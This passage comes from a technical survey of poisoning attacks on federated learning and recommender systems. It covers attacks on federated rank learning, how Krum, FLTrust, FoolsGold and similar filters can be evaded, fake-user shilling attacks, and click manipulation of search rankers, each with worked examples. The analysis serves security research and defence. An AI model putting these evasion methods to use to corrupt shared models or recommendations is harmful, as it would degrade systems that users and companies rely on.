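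The comparison with VEM has a similar problem. On FashionMNIST, with target accuracies from 50% to 70%, VEM missed the target by 3.5 to 14.7 points and ECA by 0.6 to 2.0. Four of VEM's five errors correspond to a final accuracy of about 55%, so VEM seems to have driven the model to the same level regardless of the target, as one would expect from an attack designed to do as much damage as possible. A more demanding test would switch VEM on when accuracy is above the target and off when it is below, as the baseline does with random rankings.

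ECA's own errors also grew as the target got lower. On FashionMNIST, the error was 0.76 points at a target of 70% and 1.95 at 50%. This is probably because accuracy rises quickly early in training, so the malicious clients have fewer rankings near a low target to choose from. Once they have saved a ranking, the error can't become much smaller than the difference between that ranking's accuracy and the target.

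Chen and colleagues also report that 96% of the edges that VEM and ECA manipulate don't overlap. This probably reflects the sizes of the two groups, although they present it as evidence that the attacks exploit different weaknesses. With evenly spaced totals and a malicious share of 20%, VEM's vulnerable range covers half of a layer, whereas ECA's first stage moves only the edges that have changed sides since the saved round. Those edges must lie mostly inside VEM's range, because no ballot can move an edge from outside that range across the boundary. But they are a much smaller group, so most of the edges in VEM's range are not among them.

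The average of 0.224 leaves out four of the paper's seven datasets. These are CIFAR100, which has photographs in 100 classes, and tables of location check-ins, purchases and hospital records. Control errors on these four were between 0.03 and 0.15 points when 20% of clients were malicious, and between 0.21 and 0.48 when 10% were. Changing the total number of clients or how unevenly they share the data had little effect. All the models were small, including LeNet, a network design from the 1990s. ECA should at least need less computation than VEM on larger models, since building a ballot takes little more than sorting a list.

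### What the attacker needs

ECA requires the attacker to know the model's accuracy in every round. Malicious clients can only estimate this by testing the model on their own data. When CIFAR10's 50,000 training images are divided among 1,000 clients, each gets 50. If all 200 malicious clients pooled their images and kept them out of training, they would have 10,000, enough to measure an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about 0.4 points. The control errors on CIFAR10 are 0.02 points or less, which suggests that the simulated attacker used the exact test accuracy. A real attacker would be less precise, but still precise enough for a company that wants to make a rival's model a few points worse.

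The malicious clients also have to be present when the model passes the target on its way up, so that they can save a ranking, and then vote in nearly every round after that. Zhang and colleagues found that every attack they tested on ordinary federated learning became weaker when the server drew clients at random, because the attackers could no longer corrupt the model consistently. ECA's first stage should help the attackers here, because it can restore the saved selection after a round with few malicious clients, as long as the honest clients haven't moved too many edges out of the attackers' reach.

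In a large system, 20% of clients is a lot for an attacker to control. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million devices. When they tested attacks on ordinary federated learning with 1% of clients malicious, robust aggregation rules mostly kept the loss of accuracy below 1%. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) also criticizes attack studies for assuming malicious shares of 20–50% and fixed participation, which real systems rarely allow. An attack on federated learning among a few dozen companies would need far fewer malicious clients, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk there, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

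Chen and colleagues' results with 1% of clients malicious would answer much of this criticism. On CIFAR10 with targets of 70% and 80%, the average control error was 0.823 points. With a target of 40%, the errors under five server rules ranged from 1.27 to 1.90 points. But each round uses only 25 clients, and 1% of 25 is less than one client. If ten of the 1,000 clients were malicious and the server drew 25 at random, about 78% of rounds would include no malicious clients, and nothing would maintain the boundary gap. Chen and colleagues don't explain how the attack keeps a model at 40% through such rounds when honest training would take it above 80%. If the simulation instead placed one malicious client in every round, the actual share was 4%.

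The attack is presented as stealthy mainly because its accuracy curve looks like ordinary training that has levelled off, but its rank totals look less ordinary. In the layer of 288 edges, the boundary gap would be about 1,455 points in a round with no edges to bring back, compared with a few dozen at most under honest voting. The server already calculates these totals and could check the gap with almost no extra computation. None of the nine rules in the experiments checks it, because they are applied to the clients' ballots and not the totals.

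## Choosing which clients to trust

Many robust aggregation rules score each client's update and keep the best. This is a second top-k selection, over clients instead of edges, and an attacker can try to manipulate it too. Mistakes are serious because the filter keeps the malicious client's whole update and discards that of the honest client it displaces. If five of 25 clients are malicious, dropping exactly those five defeats the attack, but dropping five honest clients instead raises the malicious share from 20% to 25%.

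### Scoring clients by distance

An update is a list of numbers, so a server can treat it as a point in space and measure how far it lies from the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, built a rule called Krum on the assumption that honest updates lie close together. If there are n clients and at most f of them are malicious, the score of client i is

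s(i) = the sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 clients j closest to i,

where gᵢ is client i's update and ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖ is the Euclidean distance between two updates. A low score is good, and the server uses only the update with the lowest one.

The score must count only the nearest neighbours. If it covered all the other clients, two malicious clients could collude. One would submit an update far from the rest to pull the average of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other would submit that average. The server would choose the average because it has the smallest total squared distance to the group. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice points in roughly the right direction on average if n is greater than 2f + 2 and the honest updates don't vary too much. The proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same source, which is seldom true of people's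 phones.

Multi-Krum selects several updates and averages them. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) defines these as the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, an ordinary top-k selection. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes another version, which runs Krum repeatedly and removes each chosen update before the next run. The example below uses the first version.

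Suppose six clients each send a single number as their update. Five are honest, one is malicious, and the server assumes f = 1. Each score then covers the 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours, and the server keeps the five clients with the best scores.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 10 | 1 + 4 + 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Honest 2 | 11 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 6 | Yes |
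| Honest 3 | 12 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Honest 4 | 13 | 1 + 4 + 9 | 14 | Yes |
| Honest 5 | 19 | 36 + 49 + 64 | 149 | No |
| Malicious | 8 | 4 + 9 + 16 | 29 | Yes |

The fifth honest client may simply have unusual data, such as a rare style of handwriting. The malicious client takes its place by sending an update closer to the others. The five honest updates average 13, and the five that Multi-Krum keeps average 10.8. Without a filter, the average of all six would have been about 12.2, so in this case the filter helps the attacker. Any malicious update above 4 would have outranked the fifth honest client's, and one just above 4 would have pulled the average down to about 10.

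### Getting chosen by Krum

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) demonstrated this displacement soon after Krum appeared. In an experiment with ten clients, Krum chose the malicious client's update in 34 of 40 rounds. The attack was meant to be targeted, but the model became inaccurate on everything because Krum applied only one update per round, usually the malicious one.

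*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) explains why a malicious update can look more trustworthy than honest ones. A model may have millions of weights, and even the best honest update is far from the average on some of them. These deviations add up. An attacker can submit an update that deviates only slightly on every weight, so that it is closer to the average overall than the honest updates are.

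Suppose honest updates vary independently around their average, with variance σ² on each of d weights. The squared distance between two honest updates is then typically 2dσ². If the attacker shifts every weight by z standard deviations from the average, the squared distance between the malicious update and a typical honest one is only (1 + z²)dσ². The malicious update therefore looks more central than an honest one as long as z is below 1. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, gives the attack's formula for choosing z. With five malicious clients out of 25, z is about 0.25. The squared distance is then 1.06dσ², about half of that between two honest updates.

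Under Krum, the server uses only one client's update, so only one malicious client has to submit the shifted update. The attacker uses the other malicious clients' data to estimate the average and spread of the honest updates.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the other malicious clients to support one malicious model. The attacker moves that model in the opposite direction to training and searches for the largest step that Krum will still select. The other malicious clients submit nearly identical models, which gives it several very close neighbours. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, Krum scores each model by its distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. Four of those neighbours are malicious for the attacker's model, so it has to be close to only 14 honest ones, whereas an honest model has to be close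 to 18 others.

In MNIST tests reported in *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), this attack raised the error rate under Krum from 10% to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Krum was still vulnerable in 2026, when *Bypassing Krum* described an attack that plants a backdoor by optimizing where the malicious update lies relative to the others.

### Scoring by direction and past behaviour

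Krum judges clients only against one another, so enough malicious clients can supply the standard by which it judges them. Cao and colleagues give the server a standard of its own. In FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset, often of about 100 examples, and trains on it in each round to produce a trusted update g₀. The trust score of client i is

trust(i) = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. An update 60 degrees from the server's gives its client a trust score of 0.5, and an update 90 degrees or more away gives a score of 0. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. Rescaling prevents a client from gaining influence by sending a very large update.

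FLTrust excludes clients that score zero or below and weights the rest by score. It doesn't select a fixed number of clients, so a malicious client can't exclude an honest one by scoring higher, though a higher score does give it a larger share of the weight. Unlike with Krum, the server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious.

Moving further from g₀ lets an attacker push the model further off course but lowers the attacker's trust score. At an angle θ, the sideways part of the update is proportional to sin θ and its weight to cos θ. Before the server rescales the weights to add up to one, the sideways push is greatest at 45 degrees, where the trust score is still 0.71. FLTrust therefore limits the attack but doesn't exclude it. This was enough in the original experiments, where the error rate on MNIST stayed at 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious and had designed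 their attack for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far any number of malicious clients can move the model, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss function (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have.

Adaptive federated averaging (AFA), from Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, adds a memory of earlier rounds. In each round, the server calculates the cosine between every update and a reference update. It discards clients whose similarity falls outside a range based on the mean, median and standard deviation of all the similarities. It also counts how often each client has passed. With starting values a and b, a client that has passed G times and failed B times has an estimated chance of

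(a + G) / (a + b + G + B)

of sending a good update, and this estimate affects its weight. If a and b are both 3, a client with seven passes and one failure has an estimate of 10/14, or 71%. Malicious clients can exploit the memory by behaving well until they have built up a reputation.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) introduced FoolsGold in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* to defend against one attacker running many fake clients. It treats similar updates as evidence of an attack, because honest clients have different data and so should send different updates, while fake clients with a common goal should send similar ones. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds, calculates the cosine between every pair of totals, and weights each client based on its similarity to its closest match.

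Suppose two fake clients have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has a similarity of 0.40 to both. The server first "pardons" the honest client by multiplying its 0.40 by 0.40/0.95, which gives 0.17. Subtracting each client's highest similarity from 1 leaves 0.05 for each fake client and 0.83 for the honest one. The server divides these by the largest, giving 0.06 and 1, and then applies a function that pushes values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1, so the fake clients get no weight.

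Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum relies on malicious clients sending nearly identical updates, which FoolsGold is designed to penalize. FoolsGold wouldn't detect a single malicious client, whose updates have no near-copies, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining their method with another, such as Multi-Krum. FoolsGold also works poorly when honest clients have similar data, because their updates resemble one another too.

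### What filtering costs without an attack

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 attacks and 17 defences on two datasets, with two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The strongest attacks on MNIST, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*, were not the strongest on CIFAR10, where random noise, reversed updates and Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage. Success against one attack on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a defence works in general.

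A second benchmark shows how much the defences themselves can cost. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, tested several of them on CIFAR10 with 20 clients. The malicious clients could switch between attacking and behaving honestly from round to round. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update stays no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The table gives percentage accuracy:

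| Server rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough*, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% malicious | *A Little Is Enough*, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 16.7 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 |

Krum lost little accuracy when 10% of the clients were malicious, but using it lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points even when nobody attacked. The drop was larger on a news recommendation task, which measured the chance that the model ranks an article the user clicked above one the user didn't (guessing gives 50%). Without an attack, plain averaging reached 65.2% and Krum only 52.9%. Readers have different interests, so a rule that uses only one reader's update in each round discards most of what the model should learn.

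FLTrust did well on MNIST in these tests too, with at least 89.9% accuracy under every attack when 60% of clients were malicious. Its collapse on CIFAR10 suggests that the original results don't hold for harder tasks.

EnCAgg requires at least two clients that are certain to be honest. It reduces the updates to two dimensions, groups those that lie close together, and keeps the group nearest the known honest clients, along with scattered updates that it can connect to that group. It still works when most clients are malicious.

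*RankFL* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filters encrypted updates by sorting their values. Encryption hides clients' data from the server but also makes poisoned updates harder to spot. Two parties compare and sort the values without decrypting them, then use the quartiles, which divide a sorted list into four equal parts, to filter out suspicious updates. Accuracy under attack was 3% higher than with the best earlier defences. Sorting has an advantage over averaging because one huge value can't move a quartile very far. But it doesn't by itself stop an attacker who stays among the middle values, as *A Little Is Enough* does on every weight. Despite its name, RankFL has clients send ordinary updates rather than rankings of edges, so it isn't a defence for FRL.

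### Choosing clients before they train

The filters above evaluate updates after training, but other schemes choose which clients train, usually to save time. Power-of-Choice, which Cho, Wang and Joshi proposed in 2020, draws a group of candidates at random, has each report its loss on its own data, and picks those with the largest losses, since the model has the most room to improve on their data. Oort, published by Lai and colleagues in 2021, ranks clients by a combination of loss and speed.

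In both schemes, the client measures its own loss, so a malicious client can report a high one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and the server draws 100 candidates and keeps the 25 with the largest losses. On average, five of the candidates are malicious. If all five report enormous losses, the server keeps them all, and they make up 20% of the round although the attacker controls only 5% of the clients. Most of the attacks on FRL assume this 20% malicious share.

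An attacker may not have to falsify its report, because a client that has swapped the labels in its own data will measure poor performance even from a good model. Oort caps unusually high scores and stops picking a client after a certain number of rounds, which limits how much a client can gain from one false report. But a false score that has been capped still puts the client near the top of the list.

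The server can avoid relying on self-reported scores by testing each client's model itself. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the server test clients' models on clean data after training to decide whose updates to include. The server also measures the shared model's accuracy on each class and assigns a high risk to classes where accuracy is low, since these may be under attack. To calculate a client's "honest score", it multiplies the client's accuracy on each class by that class's risk and adds up the results. It keeps the top p% of clients by this score.

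For example, suppose the shared model recognizes 60% of fives and 95% of eights, and the server sets each digit's risk at one minus the accuracy, which gives 0.40 for fives and 0.05 for eights. A client with 70% accuracy on fives and 90% on eights scores 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.325. A malicious client that has labelled its fives as eights might reach 10% and 95%, for a score of 0.088. The malicious client would lose its place to the first client even though it recognizes eights better.

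The scheme is designed for attacks that swap labels, and Li and colleagues found that it resisted them in tests on MNIST and FashionMNIST. A backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean images unchanged would presumably pass. An honest client with no fives in its data could also get a low score and be excluded. A poor choice of p can also let attackers in. If 25% of clients are malicious and the server keeps the top 80%, some malicious clients will be included however well the server scores them.

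None of these studies tests a reverse-rank attack on client selection. The closest tests are by Gong and colleagues, who used filters against malicious clients that reversed their rankings of edges. Malicious clients could reverse a ranking of clients only if clients ranked one another. In Krum, FLTrust and the honest-score scheme, the server calculates the scores, and in Power-of-Choice each client reports only on itself. An attacker can still promote its own clients under any of these rules.

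### Adding filters to federated rank learning

Gong and colleagues combined FRL with seven filters: Multi-Krum, AFA, FLTrust, FoolsGold, FABA, DnC and one they call "Fang". FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average, and DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most. "Fang", which Fang and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, tests the updates on clean data held by the server. For FLTrust and FoolsGold, the server multiplied each client's ranking by its trust score before adding the rankings together. They left out Krum because FRL didn't train reliably when the server used only one client's ranking.

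Each cell shows the impact, in percent, of the reverse-rank attack and then of VEM, which targets edges near the boundary. In both cases, 20% of clients are malicious.

| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR10 | FashionMNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 / 55.80 | 14.42 / 71.65 | 9.63 / 50.77 | 14.69 / 55.90 |
| Multi-Krum | 7.76 / 48.17 | 7.14 / 68.39 | 32.15 / 49.21 | 20.50 / 50.27 |
| AFA | 5.19 / 58.88 | 16.72 / 71.59 | 28.29 / 51.29 | 12.62 / 53.58 |
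| Fang | 8.53 / 40.70 | 30.05 / 70.41 | 18.67 / 40.50 | 17.08 / 43.44 |
| FABA | 4.29 / 50.19 | 19.83 / 67.80 | 14.41 / 51.40 | 21.78 / 59.89 |
| DnC | 0.82 / 51.03 | 12.16 / 64.95 | 24.03 / 56.19 | 8.73 / 54.12 |
| FLTrust | 9.93 / 51.28 | 5.12 / 64.85 | 19.84 / 53.23 | 10.52 / 53.65 |
| FoolsGold | 5.73 / 50.67 | 3.93 / 70.92 | 10.12 / 51.01 | −0.82 / 53.20 |

The filters made the reverse-rank attack more damaging in 20 of the 28 combinations of filter and dataset. Under Multi-Krum, the attack's impact rose from 0.64% to 7.76% on MNIST and from 9.63% to 32.15% on FashionMNIST.

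On CIFAR10, Multi-Krum halved the impact of the reverse-rank attack, from 14.42% to 7.14%, but the model still finished with lower accuracy than it did without a filter, at about 69.7% compared with 73.0%. Impact is measured relative to accuracy without an attack, which Multi-Krum had already lowered from 85.3% to 75.0%. None of the seven filters left CIFAR10 with higher accuracy under this attack than plain FRL had. Across all four datasets, filters improved accuracy under the attack in only five of the 28 combinations of filter and dataset, four of them on EMNIST.

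VEM's impact stayed between 40% and 72% with every filter. Most filters reduced it a little. The one that tests updates on clean data did best, possibly because it measures an update's effect on the model instead of examining the update itself. With this filter, accuracy under VEM on MNIST was about 57%, compared with 44% for plain FRL, but the filter made almost no difference on CIFAR10.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper repeats VEM's MNIST results in its test of the attack's two parts, and three of them differ from those in the main comparison. The impact is 40.70% in one place and 47.70% in the other under the Fang filter, 51.28% and 46.67% under FLTrust, and 50.67% and 49.67% under FoolsGold. The paper also gives VEM's overall average as 53.23%, but the 32 figures in the main comparison average 55.8%. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that VEM gets past the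 filters, but they make differences of a few points between filters unreliable. For instance, the Fang filter's lead on MNIST disappears if the second set of figures is right, because the impact would then be 47.70% under the Fang filter and 46.67% under FLTrust.

### Why distance is a poor guide to rankings

Gong and colleagues argue that Euclidean distance and cosine similarity don't suit FRL because honest rankings can differ within an acceptable range. Distance also gives every change of place equal weight, although the final ranking directly affects the model only through which edges fall on each side of the top-k boundary.

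In a layer of 100 edges of which the server keeps 50, a client can reverse the order of its top 50 edges and, separately, of its bottom 50 without changing which edges its ballot selects. The squared distance between the old and new ballots is 83,300. If the client instead reverses the order of the middle 24 edges, 12 on each side of the boundary, its ballot replaces 24% of the selected edges, but the squared distance is only 4,600. A filter based on squared distance would therefore give the first change a suspicion score 18 times as high as the second.

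Cosine similarity also fails to exclude reversed rankings. A harmful ordinary update can point the opposite way from the server's and get a trust score of zero, but the places in a ranking are all positive numbers, so the cosine between two rankings is always positive. For places 1 to n, the cosine between a ranking and its exact reverse is (n + 2)/(2n + 1), which is just over 0.5 in a large layer. Under FLTrust, a fully reversed ranking would therefore keep at least half the weight of a perfect one, unless the server first subtracted the average place from every entry.

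This explains why the filters fail to stop the attacks, but not why Multi-Krum makes reversal so much worse. When the server compares rankings by the position of each edge, a reversed ranking is as far as possible from the original. With five malicious clients out of 25, an honest client's Krum score covers 18 honest neighbours, while a reversed ballot's score covers four identical copies and 14 very distant honest neighbours. The reversed ballot would score better than a typical honest one only if the honest rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation below about one-eighth. Honest clients in FRL agree much more than that, so Multi-Krum should drop the reversed ballots and leave an impact near zero.

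The reason may be that clients send their rankings as lists of edge numbers. Gong and colleagues write that they applied the distance-based filters directly to the rankings. If the server compared these lists entry by entry, it would be comparing edge numbers, which are unrelated to the edges' importance. Suppose one client sends 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 2 and another sends 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, 2. The rankings differ only in the order of edges 1 and 6, which are next to each other. Comparing the position of each edge gives a squared distance of 2, because both edges have moved by one place. Comparing the lists entry by entry gives 50, out of a possible maximum of 70, because 1 has become 6 and 6 has become 1.

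In a layer with thousands of edges, small disagreements of this kind would make nearly all honest lists look unrelated. The five malicious lists are identical, so the distance between them would still be zero. Each would have only 14 distant neighbours, compared with 18 for an honest client, so Multi-Krum would select all five. Under the paper's condition for Multi-Krum, the server can keep at most 12 of the 25 clients, so the malicious share would rise from 20% to 42%. Reversed ballots would then shrink the gaps between edges to a sixth of their size instead of 60%, and far more edges near the boundary could change sides. This would fit the jump on FashionMNIST, though only the code or a repeat of the experiment could confirm it.

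FoolsGold penalizes copied ballots, and the reverse-rank attack had its lowest average impact against it, at 4.7%. This fits the idea that identical ballots matter. But with no attack, FoolsGold was the least accurate filter on every dataset. The main experiments divided the data evenly among the clients, which is when FoolsGold is most likely to mistake honest clients for fake ones.

### Comparing the selected edges instead

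A filter made for FRL could compare only which edges each client selects and ignore their order. Gong and colleagues tested such a defence against their own attack. For every pair of clients, the server counts the edges that both have in their top k%. It then averages each client's overlap with the others, splits the clients into two groups by these averages, and drops the group with the lower averages.

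| Dataset | Accuracy without attack, plain FRL | Accuracy without attack, with the defence | VEM impact, plain FRL | VEM impact, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 81.08% | 79.01% | 50.77% | 50.01% |
| CIFAR10 | 85.30% | 75.59% | 71.65% | 65.08% |

On CIFAR10, the defence lowered accuracy by 9.7 percentage points when there was no attack. Under VEM, it raised accuracy from 24.2% to about 26.4%. On FashionMNIST, the model did slightly worse with the defence even under attack. The server also has to compare 300 pairs of clients in every 25-client round, and training took three times as long on FashionMNIST and ten times as long on CIFAR10.

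Overlap is the right thing to measure, but VEM changes the edges on which honest clients already disagree, so a malicious client's overlap with the others is not much lower than an honest client's. The attacker can reduce the difference further by changing only the edges closest to the boundary. The defence mistakenly dropped about a fifth or more of the honest clients.

Part of the problem is that the server always divides the clients into two groups. Even if nobody attacks, one group still has the lower average, and the server discards it. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of defences for ordinary federated learning that always sort clients into two groups. A server could avoid this by dropping clients only when the gap between the groups is unusually large, but VEM would probably not produce such a gap.

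The reported tests don't include the reverse-rank attack, which this defence should catch easily. When the server keeps half the edges, the top half of an exactly reversed ballot is the bottom half of the honest joint ranking, so it would overlap very little with the top halves of honest ballots.

### Artificial updates and certificates

FoundationFL, a defence published in 2025, copies real updates that are far from the most extreme ones and adds the copies to the real updates before applying an existing robust rule. Gong and colleagues found that VEM still had an impact of 66.25% with 10% of clients malicious and 72.50% with 20%. They don't name the dataset, but the figures are close to those for plain FRL on CIFAR10, at 64.51% and 71.65%. They explain that the defence identifies extreme updates by their size, which rankings don't have. The server therefore copies clients' rankings more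 or less at random, which has about the same effect as drawing a larger group of clients for the round.

FLCert, which Xiaoyu Cao and three colleagues published in 2022, provably limits the effect of malicious clients. The server divides the clients into groups and trains a separate model with each group. The models then vote on each image's label. If the groups don't overlap, one malicious client can change only one vote. By the 2ε condition, the prediction therefore cannot change if the leading label is ahead by more than two votes per malicious client.

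On CIFAR10, VEM had an impact of 83.33% on FRL with FLCert when 10% of clients were malicious, and 86.53% when 20% were. If accuracy without an attack was similar to plain FRL's, the second figure would mean an accuracy of about 11.5%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only a limited number of malicious clients. With 100 malicious clients out of 1,000, a label would need to lead by more than 200 votes to be certified. The server would have to train at least 201 models, with fewer than five clients each on average. With 200 malicious clients, it would need at least 401 models, with fewer than 2.5 clients each on average. Such small groups would have little data to learn from, and their models would have to agree almost unanimously.

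With larger groups, the certificate doesn't apply, and most of the models are open to attack. If 10% of clients are malicious and each group has ten randomly chosen members, about 65% of the groups contain at least one malicious client, and VEM can attack each of those groups separately. The certificate also guarantees only that a prediction will not change, which is of little use if the models were already wrong. Gong and colleagues add that the groups' models perform poorly early in training, before the attack takes effect, and that the attack then keeps them from improving. They don't report how many groups they used or how many predictions FLCert could certify, so their result shows that VEM defeats the method at these proportions of malicious clients but doesn't test FLCert's guarantee.

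## Changing what recommenders and search systems put in the top k

A malicious client in FRL writes a ranking and sends it directly to the server. Someone who wants a product, film or web page to appear in other people's top k can rarely submit a ranking this way, because the recommender or search engine computes the scores. The attacker has to change a score indirectly, by creating fake users, faking clicks, or changing an item's text or picture.

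A recommender also makes a separate list for each person, whereas an FRL server makes one selection of edges for everybody in each round. The same film can be safely in one person's top ten and just outside another's, so one set of fake users has to work against thousands of boundaries, each with its own gap. Researchers usually measure success as an average over users or queries.

Researchers outside FRL seem not to use the name "reverse-rank attack". The "reverse bandwagon" attack in recommender research is a different method that uses fake users to demote an item. The closest equivalent is an attack on federated search in which malicious clients click on irrelevant results and skip relevant ones.

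### Fake users

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the ratings, clicks or purchases of others. An attacker can submit false ratings from fake accounts, since anyone can usually open one, or pay real people a small fee for each false rating. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) classes this as poisoning, because the fake ratings become part of the training data and keep affecting many people's recommendations. Tampering with one shopper's browsing history has a more temporary effect.

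*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) divides the items a fake user rates into three groups. The target item is the one the attacker wants to promote or demote. The selected items make the fake user resemble real ones. The filler items keep the fake accounts from all looking the same. In a "push" attack, the fake users promote the target by giving it the highest possible rating, and in a "nuke" attack, they demote it by giving it the lowest.

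In a bandwagon attack, the selected items are popular, and the fake users rate them highly. Many real users like the same items, so the fake users resemble a large part of the audience, and the attacker only needs to know which items are popular. The reverse bandwagon attack uses unpopular items instead. Zhang (2009), in *Reverse Bandwagon Profile Inject Attack against Recommender Systems*, notes that it is also known for requiring little knowledge.

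A neighbourhood-based recommender finds the people most similar to a user and averages their ratings. In one example, Alice has rated two widely disliked films, X and Y. The system finds the three viewers whose ratings of X and Y are closest to hers, then recommends the three of films A to E that those viewers rated highest on average.

| Viewer | X | Y | Squared distance from Alice | A | B | C | D | E |
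|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Fake user | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Without the fake user, the averages for films A to E are 5.00, 4.67, 4.33, 4.00 and 2.33, so Alice sees A, B and C. The fake user gives low ratings to X and Y, as most people do, and is closer to Alice than Dev is. It takes Dev's place among the three neighbours, and the averages become 4.33, 4.00, 3.33, 3.67 and 2.67. Film D replaces C in Alice's list.

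The attack succeeds in two steps, each a top-k selection. The fake user must first displace a real neighbour, which requires a close match on X and Y. Its ratings count only after that, and they shift C by 0.67 relative to D, twice the boundary gap of 0.33.

Published descriptions disagree about how the fake users should rate the unpopular items. *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) has them rate these items highly to demote a separate target. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) also calls for high ratings, but says the attacker wants to demote the unpopular items themselves. Neither version would work on Alice, because a fake user who gave X and Y five stars each would have a squared distance of 25 from her and never become her neighbour. Low ratings for widely disliked items do work,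 and they are the natural reverse of the bandwagon attack.

These attacks should also work on item-based recommenders, which compare films by how the same people rated them. Fake users who rate film C as badly as films X and Y make the three look alike, so the system predicts that people who disliked X and Y will dislike C. In the simulations in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), user-based and item-based methods were both highly vulnerable to particular fake-profile attacks, while hybrid methods seemed more robust.

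### Choosing the fake activity by calculation

Later attackers calculate what the fake users should do. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang and colleagues do this with their surrogate model of the site's recommender. They collect its training data by following a site's recommendation links from product to product, such as those in Amazon's list of what other customers also viewed, and give more weight to products nearer the top of each list. The attack worked against nine recommendation algorithms in tests on nine datasets, and it outperformed earlier attacks that had full knowledge of the algorithm and its data. For ethical reasons, the researchers attacked only their own copies of recommenders, not live websites, so the results don't account for any fraud detection a company might run.

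Some search engines and recommenders keep learning from users' clicks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) study two ways to make such a system rank a target item first.

The first is to fake clicks for a limited time. During that time, the attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears and no clicks on anything else. This is enough against two rankers, BatchRank and TopRank, because they fix parts of the order once the clicks look conclusive and don't revise them later.

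The second changes what people see rather than their clicks. The attacker uploads dummy items that are less attractive than every real one, then intercepts the results on their way to the user, for instance with a malicious browser extension. Whenever the ranker selects a rival of the target, the attacker swaps in a dummy. The user ignores the dummy, and the ranker records this as a lack of interest in the rival. In time the ranker itself ranks the target first and fills the other places with the better dummies, so the attacker has little left to swap.

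For one ranker, Wang and colleagues prove how quickly this happens. Let g be the difference between the target and a dummy in attractiveness, the chance that someone who looks at an item wants it. Over T searches, each competing item can keep the target out of first place for at most about

(3 + 81 log T) / g²

searches on average. With 50 real items, lists of five and a difference of 0.5 throughout, there are 58 such terms, and the target is guaranteed first place in at least 74% of a million searches. With a difference of 0.25, the formula guarantees nothing at a million searches, though the attack might still work.

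This formula doesn't include the score differences between the real items. An excellent rival is no safer than a mediocre one, because users never see either. The attacker wants a wide gap between the target and the dummies, whereas an attacker in FRL looks for narrow gaps between edges. The attack's weak point is access, because the proof assumes that the attacker can change the results of every search, while a browser extension reaches only the people who have installed it.

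### Reversed clicks in federated search

In federated learning to rank, several clients train a shared search model from their own users' clicks. Hospitals might do this to search patient records they can't pool. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, tested attacks on such a system with ten clients, one to four of them malicious. They used four standard search datasets, three of them from commercial search engines. Each client ran five searches between updates, for 10,000 updates in all.

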